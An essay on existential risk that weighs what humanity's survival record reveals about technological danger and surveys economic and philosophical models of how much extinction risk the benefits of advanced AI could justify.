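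In both directions, the unfairness is greatest when the people who choose are not the people who bear the burden. Emigrants who accept years of hard work so that their children can go to university place that burden only on themselves. The governments that paid to eradicate smallpox came close to that standard, since their own citizens escaped the disease along with everyone born later.

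## What a record of survival can show

Descendants' approval doesn't give anyone permission to gamble, but the past could still help us estimate the odds. No technology has ended humanity so far, which may be evidence that the next one won't, but it doesn't show that the base rate of human extinction is zero, as some optimists claim. Similarly, a driver who has gone a year without an accident could still have one. How much his record shows depends on how far he has driven and whether the roads ahead are like the ones he knows.

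### Fifty technologies

Suppose humanity has adopted 50 major technologies, each with the same small risk of killing everyone. The chance of surviving all 50 is (1 − risk)⁵⁰.

| Risk from each technology | Chance of surviving all 50 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 10% | 0.5% |

A clean record is good evidence against large risks but does little to distinguish between small ones. Survival is about eight times as likely if the risk was 1% as it is if the risk was 5%, so someone who initially thought those two figures equally likely should now be about 89% confident in the lower one. But survival is only about 1.6 times as likely if the risk was 0.1% as it is if the risk was 1%.

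The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for turning such a record into a forecast:

chance of disaster next time = (past disasters + 1) ÷ (past cases + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession assumes that every possible rate of disaster is equally likely before any cases are observed. After 50 cases with no disasters, it puts the chance of disaster in the next case at 1 in 52, or about 2%. This is not a measure of the real risk of any innovation, but it shows roughly how low an estimate 50 cases without a disaster can support when there is no other evidence.

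The calculation also treats the 50 technologies as equally dangerous. This greatly overstates the evidence from survival, because some of them, such as the bicycle, could not have killed everyone. Suppose only three of the 50 had any chance of ending humanity. Humanity would have had a 97% chance of surviving all three if each carried a 1% risk, and an 86% chance if each carried a 5% risk. The evidence for the lower risk then becomes very weak, falling from about 8 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1.

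Eighty years without a nuclear war would be only about twice as likely with an annual risk of 0.1% as with one of 1%, so the record does little to show which is right. An annual risk of 1% would mean a 63% chance of war over the next century.

### The anthropic shadow

Some people think even these modest conclusions are too strong. If a technology had killed everyone in 1900, nobody would be alive to record the failure in the table. Anyone alive to count will therefore find 50 successes out of 50, whether the risks were tiny or enormous. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because only some outcomes leave observers.

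The best-known version of this worry is in *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), which is mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Its simplest model has a chance P that a disaster happens in some period and a chance Q that people survive it.

Take 1,000 planets like Earth, with P at 50% and Q at 10%. The disaster strikes 500 planets and kills everyone on 450 of them. People are left to look back on 550 planets, and on only 50 of those will they find the disaster in their past. They would put its chance at 50 in 550, or 1 in 11, when it was really 1 in 2. In general,

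apparent chance = P × Q ÷ (1 − P + P × Q)

and in this example the true chance is 5.5 times the apparent one. The gap widens as the disaster becomes deadlier. If it always kills everyone, survivors never find one in their past, however common it is. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates from history for events of that kind.

In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle colliders could not destroy the Earth, because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon with far greater energy for 4.5 billion years and both are still here. Ćirković and colleagues answer that this record should not reassure us, since we would not be around to discuss it if such a collision had destroyed the Earth.

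If they are right, the evidence from the 50 technologies disappears. An optimist could still learn from disasters that people survived, but not from the fact that no disaster has killed everyone.

### Jack, Jill and two guns

The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks the worry rests on a mistake. He argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that a long historical record is as good a guide to the risk of deadly disasters as a long series of coin tosses is to a coin's bias. He accepts the calculation about the planets but points out that it takes survival for granted, when survival is itself evidence that disasters are rare.

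Suppose Jack looks back over 22 periods and finds two eruptions, each of which people had a 10% chance of surviving. He wants to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11.

| | If the chance is 1 in 2 | If the chance is 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that people survive all 22 periods | 0.0002% | 15% |
| Chance that survivors find exactly two eruptions | 28% | 2% |
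| Chance of both | 0.00006% | 0.28% |

The second row shows the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Among survivors, a record of two eruptions is about 15 times as likely on the dangerous planet as on the calm one. But the first row shows that surviving at all is about 79,000 times as likely on the calm planet. Together, these ratios favour the calm planet by about 5,000 to 1. Jack would get the same answer if he had tossed a coin 22 times, with no risk to anyone, and seen two heads.

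Thomas compares the mistake to interpreting a medical test without considering how common the disease is. The most natural reply is that Jack could not have found anything other than survival, so he learns nothing from finding it. Thomas answers by imagining Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no danger of extinction. Jill could have seen life on Earth end but saw that it did not, and nobody doubts that she may treat this as evidence. Jack knows the same history and can even know that Jill exists. The only fact he has that she lacks is that he is Jack, and it is hard to see what he could learn from that about volcanoes.

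What people can learn from survival therefore depends on what their evidence is, not on whether it could have been different. Suppose a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. She has learned almost nothing, because she would have found ten such people even if the diet were unhealthy. If she had picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, she would have learned a good deal. Yet in both cases she ends up with ten centenarians, none of whom could have died of a heart attack at sixty.

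*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a game of Russian roulette to test whether survival is evidence about risk. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. If survival were no evidence about which gun you had, you would have no reason to prefer keeping it or switching for a second round. But players who keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive both about once in 1,000. One commenter defended the anthropic shadow by arguing that we see only the histories in which we survive, but later withdrew the argument.

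The essay finds that the shadow returns only if there are a very large number of inhabited planets and we think of ourselves as a random pick from the observers who live at exactly our stage of their planet's history. If the group includes observers who live at other times, the shadow disappears. Restricting the group in this way is odd, and Bostrom himself has argued that conclusions of this sort deserve trust only if they hold for different choices of group.

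On that ground Bostrom rejects the Doomsday Argument, which holds that humanity will probably end fairly soon because otherwise we would be living surprisingly early in its history. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, instead rejects it on the principle that people should normally match their confidence to the chances they know, and he uses the same principle against the anthropic shadow. He expects other philosophers to dispute this second step. But anyone who gives up the principle to keep the anthropic shadow still has to give a sensible account of the two guns, which looks difficult.

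The critics seem to me to have the better argument, though the practical difference can be smaller than the dispute suggests. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid the shadow when estimating how often empty space might collapse and destroy every planet nearby. They reasoned that if collapses were frequent, observers would mostly live on planets that formed early, whereas the Earth formed late. They concluded with 95% confidence that collapses happen on average no more than once in 2.5 billion years. Thomas gets 4.5 billion years simply from the fact that none has happened yet, and either figure makes the risk within a human lifetime tiny.

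Humanity's survival is strong evidence that the risk of extinction from natural hazards is low. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated in 2019 that surviving this long would be about a million times more likely if the annual extinction risk were 1 in 100 million than if it were 1 in 14,000. Volcanoes and asteroids threatened people in much the same way every year, so each year tested the same danger again, whereas each new technology poses a different danger that has not been tested before.

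### Bostrom's urn

The second argument against relying on survival, which does not depend on who is left to observe it, comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. The paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black one would by default destroy the civilization that invents it. Bostrom writes that "we have just been lucky" not to have drawn a black ball yet, and he does not credit good policy.

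Suppose one ball in 1,000 is black. The chance of drawing no black balls in 50 draws is 95%, so our record so far gives almost no reason to doubt that assumption. But the chance of drawing a black ball is 63% over the next 1,000 draws and more than 99% over the next 5,000. An optimist can therefore be right that the next technology is probably safe, even though a civilization that keeps drawing without improving its defences will almost certainly destroy itself.

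Bostrom's main example starts from a real event in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of extracting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Scientists later learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make.

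Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear bomb had needed only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and any clever student could eventually have worked out how to build one alone. Some people would have used the knowledge, out of hatred or for ransom. In Bostrom's more hopeful version, people abandon the cities and give up electricity and glass, and the police execute anyone they catch with the materials.

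Nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to build because of the properties of uranium, not because of any policy, and nobody knew in 1933 that they would be. *How vulnerable is the world?*, by Bostrom and van der Merwe, imagines a similar case for the climate, in which the same emissions would have warmed the planet by 20°C. The chemical industry's choice of chlorine over bromine for its coolants was similarly lucky.

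Bostrom overstates the role of luck, though. He himself partly credits treaties with limiting nuclear weapons to nine states, and governments did ban CFCs. He also doesn't claim to know that the urn contains a black ball. His hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world has far stronger policing or global government. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks nobody has grounds to be confident that it is false.

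He also notes that some inventions have already been black balls for people who did not invent them. European ships and weapons were a catastrophe for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Humanity survived that period, but survival is a very coarse measure of the outcome.

Milan Ćirković, the astronomer who led the work on the anthropic shadow, argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the urn is a poor model of invention because inventors do not draw at random. Each technology grows out of earlier ones, so in principle people could map the branches and find the dangerous ones before reaching them. He compares this to how a good car mechanic can tell what is likely to fail without knowing every part in detail. He answers the objection that the map would be impossibly complicated by pointing out that people have often been wrong about what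 is impossible, as Auguste Comte was when he said that nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of. He admits that this does not prove that anyone can draw the map.

His point about order should worry optimists more than it worries Bostrom. If powerful technologies have to be built from earlier ones, they come late. For most of history, nobody had anything that could have killed everyone, however careless they were, so humanity's survival through that period is no evidence about how dangerous later technologies are.

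### Which past cases count

Any forecast from the record depends on which cases are included. Replying to Tyler Cowen in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander counts a hundred major inventions since farming began, none of which killed humanity, so the base rate of extinction is about 0%. He then counts about a dozen occasions when, by his account, a more intelligent human-like species wiped out its predecessor every time, so the base rate is about 100%. People who argue about AI call disputes over which cases to count "reference class tennis".

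Laplace's rule shows how much the players' estimates can differ. The middle row adds a third group, machines whose builders or funders had someone check beforehand whether the machines might destroy the world. This group includes the first atomic bomb and the particle colliders.

| Comparison class | Cases | Disasters | Chance next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major inventions since farming | 100 | 0 | 1% |
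| Machines checked for danger to the whole world | 2 | 0 | 25% |
| More intelligent successor species | 12 | 12 | 93% |

None of these figures is very reliable. The 25% comes almost entirely from the rule's starting assumption, since two cases can hardly change it. The 93% depends on counting species as victims of their successors when they may simply have evolved into them, although Bostrom thinks superior technology probably did help our own species displace the Neanderthals. The 1% is based on the most cases, but those cases have the least in common.

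The widest class has some merit. Nobody has examples of a technology that does not exist yet, and one can easily get whatever answer one wants by choosing a narrow class for the occasion. Many people also look for the worst in anything new, and the long record is a useful check on that habit. But the widest class is only a starting point. A doctor with no information about a patient might begin with the average survival rate for the whole hospital, but she would be foolish to keep relying on it once she had the test results.

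Alexander's own example is an alien spaceship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. No alien ship has ever killed anyone, but that would not be reassuring. Nor could we list a hundred things the aliens might want and conclude that the chance of their killing us is 1%, because the items on the list may not be equally likely. Alexander is answering Cowen's claim that extinction is only one distant possibility among many. He estimates a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction, and complains that Cowen offers no number at all. The complaint is fair, but 33% is Alexander's overall judgement, and none of the base rates in the table would lead to it.

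### Coffee and moonshine

Alexander also discusses a cruder argument, which he says he hears constantly, that AI will be fine because people once feared coffee and it turned out to be fine. He points out that one false alarm shows only that false alarms happen. The example would count as evidence if false alarms were more common than warnings that people wrongly ignored, and he doubts that anyone has shown this. Tobacco and lead in petrol are cases where people worried too little.

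How the speaker found the example also matters. Alexander imagines someone who predicts that Russia will win a war because it has good tanks. If that person set out to collect points in Russia's favour, finding one is no surprise, and the listener should hardly change her mind. The same goes for any list of groundless panics compiled by someone who wants to show that panics are groundless.

Alexander then admits that his own side argues this way too. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about the dangers of AI, often points out that Rutherford ruled out nuclear energy less than a day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Alexander had always taken this as a useful warning against being sure that superintelligent AI is impossible. He now sees that it has the same form as the argument about coffee. People wrongly called one thing impossible, so they may be wrong to call another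 impossible. Ćirković's remark about Comte and the stars works the same way.

Alexander finds no fully satisfying defence of the habit. A single case can refute a claim of absolute certainty, but few people make that claim, and one case doesn't show what the odds are.

### Warnings that came true

Many of the warnings people now laugh at were accurate. Rulers feared that people might plot revolution in coffee houses, and Alexander notes that people did, before both the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which a king warns that writing will weaken people's memories, and hardly anyone today can recite the *Iliad*. The Luddites said machines would take away their living, and for many of them, machines did.

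In such cases the pessimists were right about the harm, and later generations decided that the gains were worth it. That makes Marc Andreessen's list of moral panics weaker evidence than it looks, because a correct prediction of loss is still correct even if people born later don't miss what their ancestors lost.

Other warnings look mistaken because people acted on them. No worldwide ozone catastrophe had occurred by 2026, so someone too young to remember the 1980s might count the ozone hole among the scares that came to nothing. Showing that the warning was right requires an estimate of what would have happened without the ban, such as Paul Newman's simulation. A list of predictions that did not come true can include both false alarms and warnings that worked, with no way to tell them apart from the list alone.

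The same problem can make people who give warnings look more right than they were. Those who stopped a reactor can say that they prevented an accident, and nobody can prove them wrong, because the reactor never ran. Neither side can settle the matter by counting, so someone has to look at each warning and ask what it predicted, whether anyone acted on it, and what would probably have happened otherwise. Yandell Henderson's 1925 warning about leaded petrol is one of the few easy cases, because governments largely ignored him for decades and the harm he described happened.

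### Failures that people can see

The record is strongest for technologies whose failures are local and visible. Boiler explosions, train collisions and plane crashes killed some people but left others to investigate. History contains thousands of these accidents, so people can estimate how often the machines fail and how well engineers have learned to fix them. No selection effect distorts these estimates, because there were always people left to record what happened.

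The number of trials is also far larger than 50. Ten thousand trials without a serious accident would bring Laplace's estimate of the risk down to about 0.01%, if the next trial resembles the others. That justifies a strong presumption in favour of a new kind of bridge, or of a drug that doctors test on a few volunteers first. Anyone who wants to stop either one should have to explain how it could fail without its makers noticing in time.

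A record of survival is weaker evidence of safety when harm is slow or hard to trace, or when a technology reaches everyone at once. Leaded petrol met both conditions. For a failure that would leave no survivors, the record can only be clean, and it would stay clean until the day of the failure even if the risk were high.

Smaller failures can sometimes provide evidence that a record of survival lacks. Ćirković and colleagues suggest that scientists could improve their estimates of giant asteroid impacts by extrapolating from smaller craters and comparing the Earth with other planets and moons. Similarly, the false alarms and near-launches of the Cold War are better evidence of the danger of nuclear war than the years of peace are, because a real war could begin the same way. But this works only if the large disaster would have the same causes as the small ones. A family that has put out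 several pan fires has learned something about its risk of losing the house to a fire, but nothing about its risk of losing it to a flood.

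## How much risk the benefits could justify

Even someone who knew exactly how likely a technology was to kill everyone would still have to decide whether its benefits were worth that chance. Descendants can't help with that decision, because they judge after the outcome is known, and surviving a risk doesn't show how much a good outcome is worth. Four calculations made in advance give answers for the acceptable risk that range from almost zero to 97%. The arithmetic is sound in all four, but they rest on different assumptions about how much extra wealth or extra years of life are worth, and about whose lives to count.

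### Betting half

In *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines a gambler with $1,000 who can bet once a day on a coin flip, either doubling her stake or losing it. She guesses right 75% of the time, so each dollar she bets becomes $1.50 on average. If she bets everything every time, her average wealth after five bets is $1,000 × 1.5⁵, or about $7,600. But she has only a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of winning all five, and in the other 76% of cases she has nothing. The chance that she still has any money after 50 bets is less than one in a million.

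In 1956 the physicist John Kelly published a rule for how much to stake. For bets at even money it is

share to stake = chance of winning − chance of losing

which here is 75% − 25%, or half. If she wins three flips in every four, staking half multiplies her money by 1.5 three times and by 0.5 once, which works out at about 14% growth per flip. The table shows how she would do with other stakes.

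| Share staked each time | Average wealth after 20 flips | Wealth after 15 wins and 5 losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,653 | $2,467 |
| 50% | $86,736 | $13,684 |
| 90% | $1.7 million | $152 |
| 100% | $3.3 million | $0 |

The average keeps rising with the stake because a few extremely lucky gamblers pull it up, but a gambler with ordinary luck does best by staking half.

This is why Alexander wants a society to spread its bets on technology. Leaded petrol, CFCs and thalidomide were losing bets, but society mostly recovered and could go on betting. He compares a technology that could destroy the world to "betting 100%". If people tried ten things like nuclear power, each with even odds of going well, he expects that a few people would die in accidents and everyone else would be safe and rich. If they tried ten things like AI at the same odds, the chance that anyone was left alive would be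 1 in 1,024. That figure depends heavily on the odds, and with a 2% risk each time it would be 82%.

Kelly's rule also assumes that every doubling of a gambler's money is worth the same to her, whether from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $1 million to $2 million. Economists call this logarithmic utility. If each extra dollar were worth as much to her as the last, she should bet everything and accept the 76% chance of ruin. If extra money lost its value faster than the rule assumes, she should bet less than half, perhaps 27%. The economist Paul Samuelson made this objection to Kelly's admirers for years.

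Logarithmic utility is also awkward because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so this gambler would refuse even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything, whatever she might win. Alexander does not go that far. He supposes that the first vaccination had about one chance in 100 billion of producing a germ that killed everybody, and he doesn't think that was a reason to stop. His argument is a good one against repeatedly staking everything at poor odds, but it doesn't help us find the limit somewhere between one in 100 billion and one in two.

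Another reply is that refusing a technology is also a bet. The gambler can keep half her money safe in her pocket, whereas humanity faces pandemics and nuclear war whether or not it builds AI. But other dangers don't automatically justify a larger stake. Suppose that on one day in a hundred a thief takes half of whatever the gambler has. She should still bet half her money each day, because betting doesn't change the chance of theft. She would have a reason to bet more only if winning let her buy a lock. Likewise, pandemics and nuclear war are a reason to take more risk with AI only if AI would help reduce those dangers.

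### A year sooner

In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord asks whether progress makes humanity safer or brings its end closer. He considers what would happen if science, technology, the economy and moral norms all moved a year ahead of where they would have been. Most economists would call this a lasting benefit, since each later generation would be a little better off. Ord points out that the benefit depends on what eventually ends humanity.

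To see why, suppose humanity has four years left, and quality of life in successive years will be 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| A year ahead, same end date | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| A year ahead, end comes a year sooner | 2 | 3 | 4 | | 9 |

If the end date is fixed, advancing progress by a year means people skip a year at the present quality of life and gain one at the highest. An asteroid, for example, would come on the same date however advanced its victims were. But if people are heading towards an invention that will destroy them, advancing progress also brings that invention forward, so they skip the first year and get nothing in return. Ord compares this with skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better.

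Historians can therefore be right that progress has made lives longer and richer without showing that having more of it sooner is good. Their evidence is about quality of life, not about whether progress has also been shortening the future. Ord thinks economists overlook this because their models usually let progress continue forever, so there is always another year of it to bring forward. Other models discount later well-being merely because it is later. Ord finds it troubling to argue for progress on that basis, because doing so takes from people in the future to benefit people today.

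His argument applies only to speeding everything up together. He does not argue that advancing progress is bad, and he thinks both kinds of ending are very plausible. The argument is compatible with the view that progress is better than stagnation and worth protecting, and with speeding up some kinds of progress, such as better institutions, while perhaps delaying others.

Advocates of progress have a reply in the same arithmetic. If nobody knows which kind of ending lies ahead, getting a year ahead is worthwhile on average when

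chance that the end date is fixed × quality of the extra final year > quality of the year skipped

In the example, the extra year is worth 5 and the skipped year 1, so a 20% chance of a fixed end date is enough. If life keeps improving for centuries, a much smaller chance would be enough. This is a strong reply if quality of life keeps rising until the end.

A more ambitious reply is that progress can postpone the end of humanity. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that humanity may be passing through a "time of perils", when it is advanced enough to build doomsday technologies but too poor to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth would get it through sooner. If the perilous period carried a risk of 0.2% a year, shortening it from 100 years to 50 would cut the total risk from 18% to about 10%. Faster growth reduces the risk from dangers that recur every year, such as an accidental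 nuclear war, but not from dangers that come with particular inventions, because humanity meets the same inventions however fast it goes. Ord also doubts that progress can save us from much natural danger, since there is so little of it, and the dangers that progress creates seem larger.

### What extra wealth is worth

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth. He imagines that AI raises growth to 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but might kill everyone. His 2025 slides, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, summarize the results. The tolerable risk is either about 33% or at most 2%, depending on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If AI also halves death rates, the tolerable risk rises to around 25%, even for cautious people.

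In the 2023 working paper, Jones first estimates what a year of life is worth. Americans' choices about risk imply that preventing the death of a 40-year-old with 40 years left is worth about $10 million, or $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Jones calls this number v.

Now suppose that people can run the AI for as many years as they like. Each year raises consumption by a share g, here 10%, and carries a chance δ of killing everyone, here 1%. The expected cost of one more year is δ × v, or 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so they keep going. As they get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and less use for extra goods. They should stop when δ × v equals g, that is, when

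v = g ÷ δ

which is 10 with these numbers. How soon v gets there depends on a quantity called γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, which is Kelly's logarithmic case, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much. In the table, c is consumption compared with today's.

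| γ | Value of a year of life, v | Consumption when v reaches 10 | Years of running AI | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should use the AI only while v is at most 5. Since v is already 6, they should never switch it on, whichever row of the table describes them. Jones says he made up both annual risks for illustration. Because doubling a made-up number can change the answer from 40 years to none, the table is much more useful for showing what matters than for recommending a policy.

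Kelly's gambler and the person in the first row have the same attitude to money, but the gambler refuses any chance of losing everything and the other accepts one chance in three. They differ because Jones treats death as losing the value of the years a person would have lived, which is a large but finite loss. Treating death as zero consumption would make it infinitely bad. Whether extinction is more like the gambler's infinite loss or like many ordinary deaths at once is a moral question that we can't answer with either formula.

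Jones next considers a single choice between using the AI forever and never using it, with all the risk at the start. He assumes that consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI, and he includes the case of an instant "singularity" that makes consumption infinite. These are the largest risks worth taking in the 2023 version.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved |
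|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk when γ is 2 or more, because the value of extra consumption then falls quickly as people get richer. At γ = 2, on Jones's scale, a year of life is worth 6 today and 7 with infinite consumption. Someone who risks the 6 to gain 1 more should accept at most a 1 in 7 chance of losing it, or 14%. Ordinary growth would have brought part of that gain anyway, and accounting for that halves the figure to 7.1%.

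Economists often use a γ of 2 or more, so the low figures are more relevant for most people in rich countries. Poorer people have more to gain, so someone who consumes half the American average and has a γ of 2 would accept the AI that is too dangerous for the average American, at least until her consumption had risen by about 70%. Jones suggests in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* that the people building AI may also be unusually willing to gamble. Jones (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that AI laboratories do not bear the risks they impose on everyone else. A company can therefore rationally accept a danger that nearly all its customers would refuse.

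### Why longer lives change the answer

As people grow richer, further consumption improves each year of life by less and less. A lower death rate gives them more years, which are, in Jones's phrase, "in the same units" as the lives at risk, so the value of those years does not diminish in the same way.

His example cuts the chance of dying from 1% a year to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. He also discounts the future by 1% a year, so the 100 years are worth 50 today and the 200 years about 67. Living with AI is worth more than living without it as long as

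(1 − risk) × 67 > 50

and so the longer lives alone justify a risk of up to 25%. Without discounting, the comparison would be 200 years with 100, and the limit would be 50%. From one person's point of view this is reasonable enough, because dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are equally fatal. Jones acknowledges, though, that his method treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people disagree.

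Jones counts people not yet born, although discounting reduces their weight. In the 2023 version, everyone alive a century from now together counts for about 14% as much as everyone alive today, before allowing for economic growth. If AI does not lengthen lives, discounting the future less pushes the tolerable risk towards zero, because there is more to lose. If AI does lengthen lives, later generations gain too, and discounting less raised the tolerable risk above 90% in the 2023 version. In his 2025 slides, Jones reports only that large risks, of about 25%, stay acceptable when the social discount rate is zero.

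All these calculations treat the level of risk as fixed. Tom Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by letting people pause AI to lower the risk. In his model, a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9% raises expected welfare by up to 3.27% in some cases. In others it lowers welfare by around 0.4%, because people wait longer for the growth. He also allows ordinary growth to continue after the AI stops. In the case where this matters most, people should run the AI for 15 years instead of 37. He warns against taking the figures too literally.

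People can also spend money on safety. Jones estimates that, at the usual value of life, an American should pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, more than a year's output per person. He ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk of an AI catastrophe between 0 and 2% and how far spending could reduce it. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of national output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce. This calculation gives no weight to future generations, so even entirely selfish people should hesitate to accept a risk that they could cheaply reduce.

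### Forty years or 1,400

The highest figure comes from Nick Bostrom, whose urn of inventions warns of the opposite danger. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the average person alive today to have about 40 years left. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, goes well, he expects it to cure ageing. He assumes that everyone would then face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of some 1,400 more years. If launching it has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

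(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

that is, when x is below 97%. Bostrom also tries a much smaller benefit, in which people get 60 years instead of 40. The limit is then 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for advanced heart disease. A patient who refuses the operation will probably die within months, while one who accepts might die during surgery but could gain many years. He thinks Russian roulette is a mistaken comparison, because a person who declines to play is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom writes that everyone now alive will die within a few decades if nothing changes.

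In Bostrom's timing model, every year of waiting lets researchers reduce the risk of launching advanced AI by learning more about safety, but about 2.5% of the people waiting die. Waiting is worthwhile only while the yearly fall in risk is worth more than those deaths. If the risk falls by a tenth of its level each year, his formula implies that people should launch immediately when it starts at 5%. When it starts at 50%, they should wait a little over nine years, until it has fallen to about 19%. With no progress on safety, they should launch immediately even at 95%, because a 5% chance of 1,400 years is worth 70 years and waiting would gain them nothing.

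People may value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth, and few would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. To account for this, Bostrom values 1,400 years at about 14 times as much as 40, instead of 35 times, which lowers the simple limit only from 97% to about 93%. He also finds that discounting the future usually lengthens the wait. Effective treatments for ageing that did not need superintelligence would lengthen it too, because people would then lose less by waiting.

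He advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing, perhaps for months or a few years, to study it before full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest during that pause, because researchers would have the real system to test. He also warns that a badly run pause could push the work into secret military programmes or become a permanent ban. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

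Some living people would gain much more than others. If AI adds only 20 years of life, as before, a woman of 85 with six years left should accept a risk of up to 77%, while a ten-year-old with 70 years left should refuse anything above 22%. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick should generally prefer an earlier launch. He adds that giving priority to the worst-off would shorten the wait further.

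### Häggström's objections

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström agrees that superintelligence might extend lives enormously. His main objection is to Bostrom's use of a *person-affecting view*, which judges an act only by its effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever is done. Bostrom states this restriction openly and leaves an analysis that includes all possible future people for later work. Häggström finds the choice startling because Bostrom made his name by stressing how much the distant future matters. He calls the restriction a "deniability clause", because Bostrom can always say that he was only working out what one view implies.

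Philosophers often work out the consequences of views they don't hold, and Bostrom's subtitle does mention "existing people". But his abstract compares superintelligence to surgery before it mentions any restriction, and a politician might well stop reading there. Häggström's title is less fair, since Bostrom wants to slow down at the most dangerous stage.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures how long and how well people live but largely ignores what they want. He suspects, without a survey to support it, that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. Still, 97% is only the risk at which life expectancy breaks even, and Jones's results for γ of 2 or 3 show that a cautious person may want to stay far below it.

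Bostrom notes that a grandmother might want to delay for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want to hurry for hers, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. That can only be true among people who are already alive. People who will be born in 2150 can't want us to hurry for our own sake, so concern for later generations always favours waiting if waiting makes the launch safer.

The strongest objection to the comparison with surgery concerns consent. A heart patient accepts the risk for himself, and his operation doesn't endanger anyone else. Launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused. Häggström accepts that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Nobody has a procedure for obtaining that, and it would still expose a large minority against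 its will, but it is a much stricter test than adding up life expectancies.

### Who collects the winnings

Most of the benefits of industrialization went to the Manchester labourer's descendants. In Bostrom's calculation, the people who take the risk of AI also get the benefits, as vaccinated children do, which makes the gamble fairer to the living than industrialization was. But if it failed, it would also prevent every later generation from existing, and his calculation doesn't count that as a loss.

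An earlier generation could have used the same reasoning. Suppose inventors in 1830 had built a machine with a 90% chance of killing everyone on Earth and a 10% chance of giving everyone 1,400 more years of life. If people then had about 30 years left on average, using the machine would have raised that to an expected 140 years. On the person-affecting view, as Bostrom applies it, they should have switched it on. Most of us would think this monstrous, partly because the generations born since 1830 would probably never have existed. A defender of the view can answer that nobody is wronged by never being born, a position philosophers take seriously. But anyone who gives that answer can no longer use the argument from past gambles, because it depends on what descendants would say.

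The interests of living people and later generations differ most over whether to delay superintelligence. Suppose that launching it today carries a 20% risk of extinction, and that waiting 50 years would reduce the risk to 5%. On Bostrom's assumptions, an average person alive today can expect 1,120 years of life if the launch happens now and about 410 if it happens later, because she would probably die while waiting. But the delay raises the chance that later generations will exist at all from 80% to 95%. Even if other dangers carried a 0.1% risk of extinction in each of those 50 years, the chance would still be about 90%. In 2003 Bostrom argued that, when all possible future people count, even a very long delay can be justified if it makes extinction less likely.

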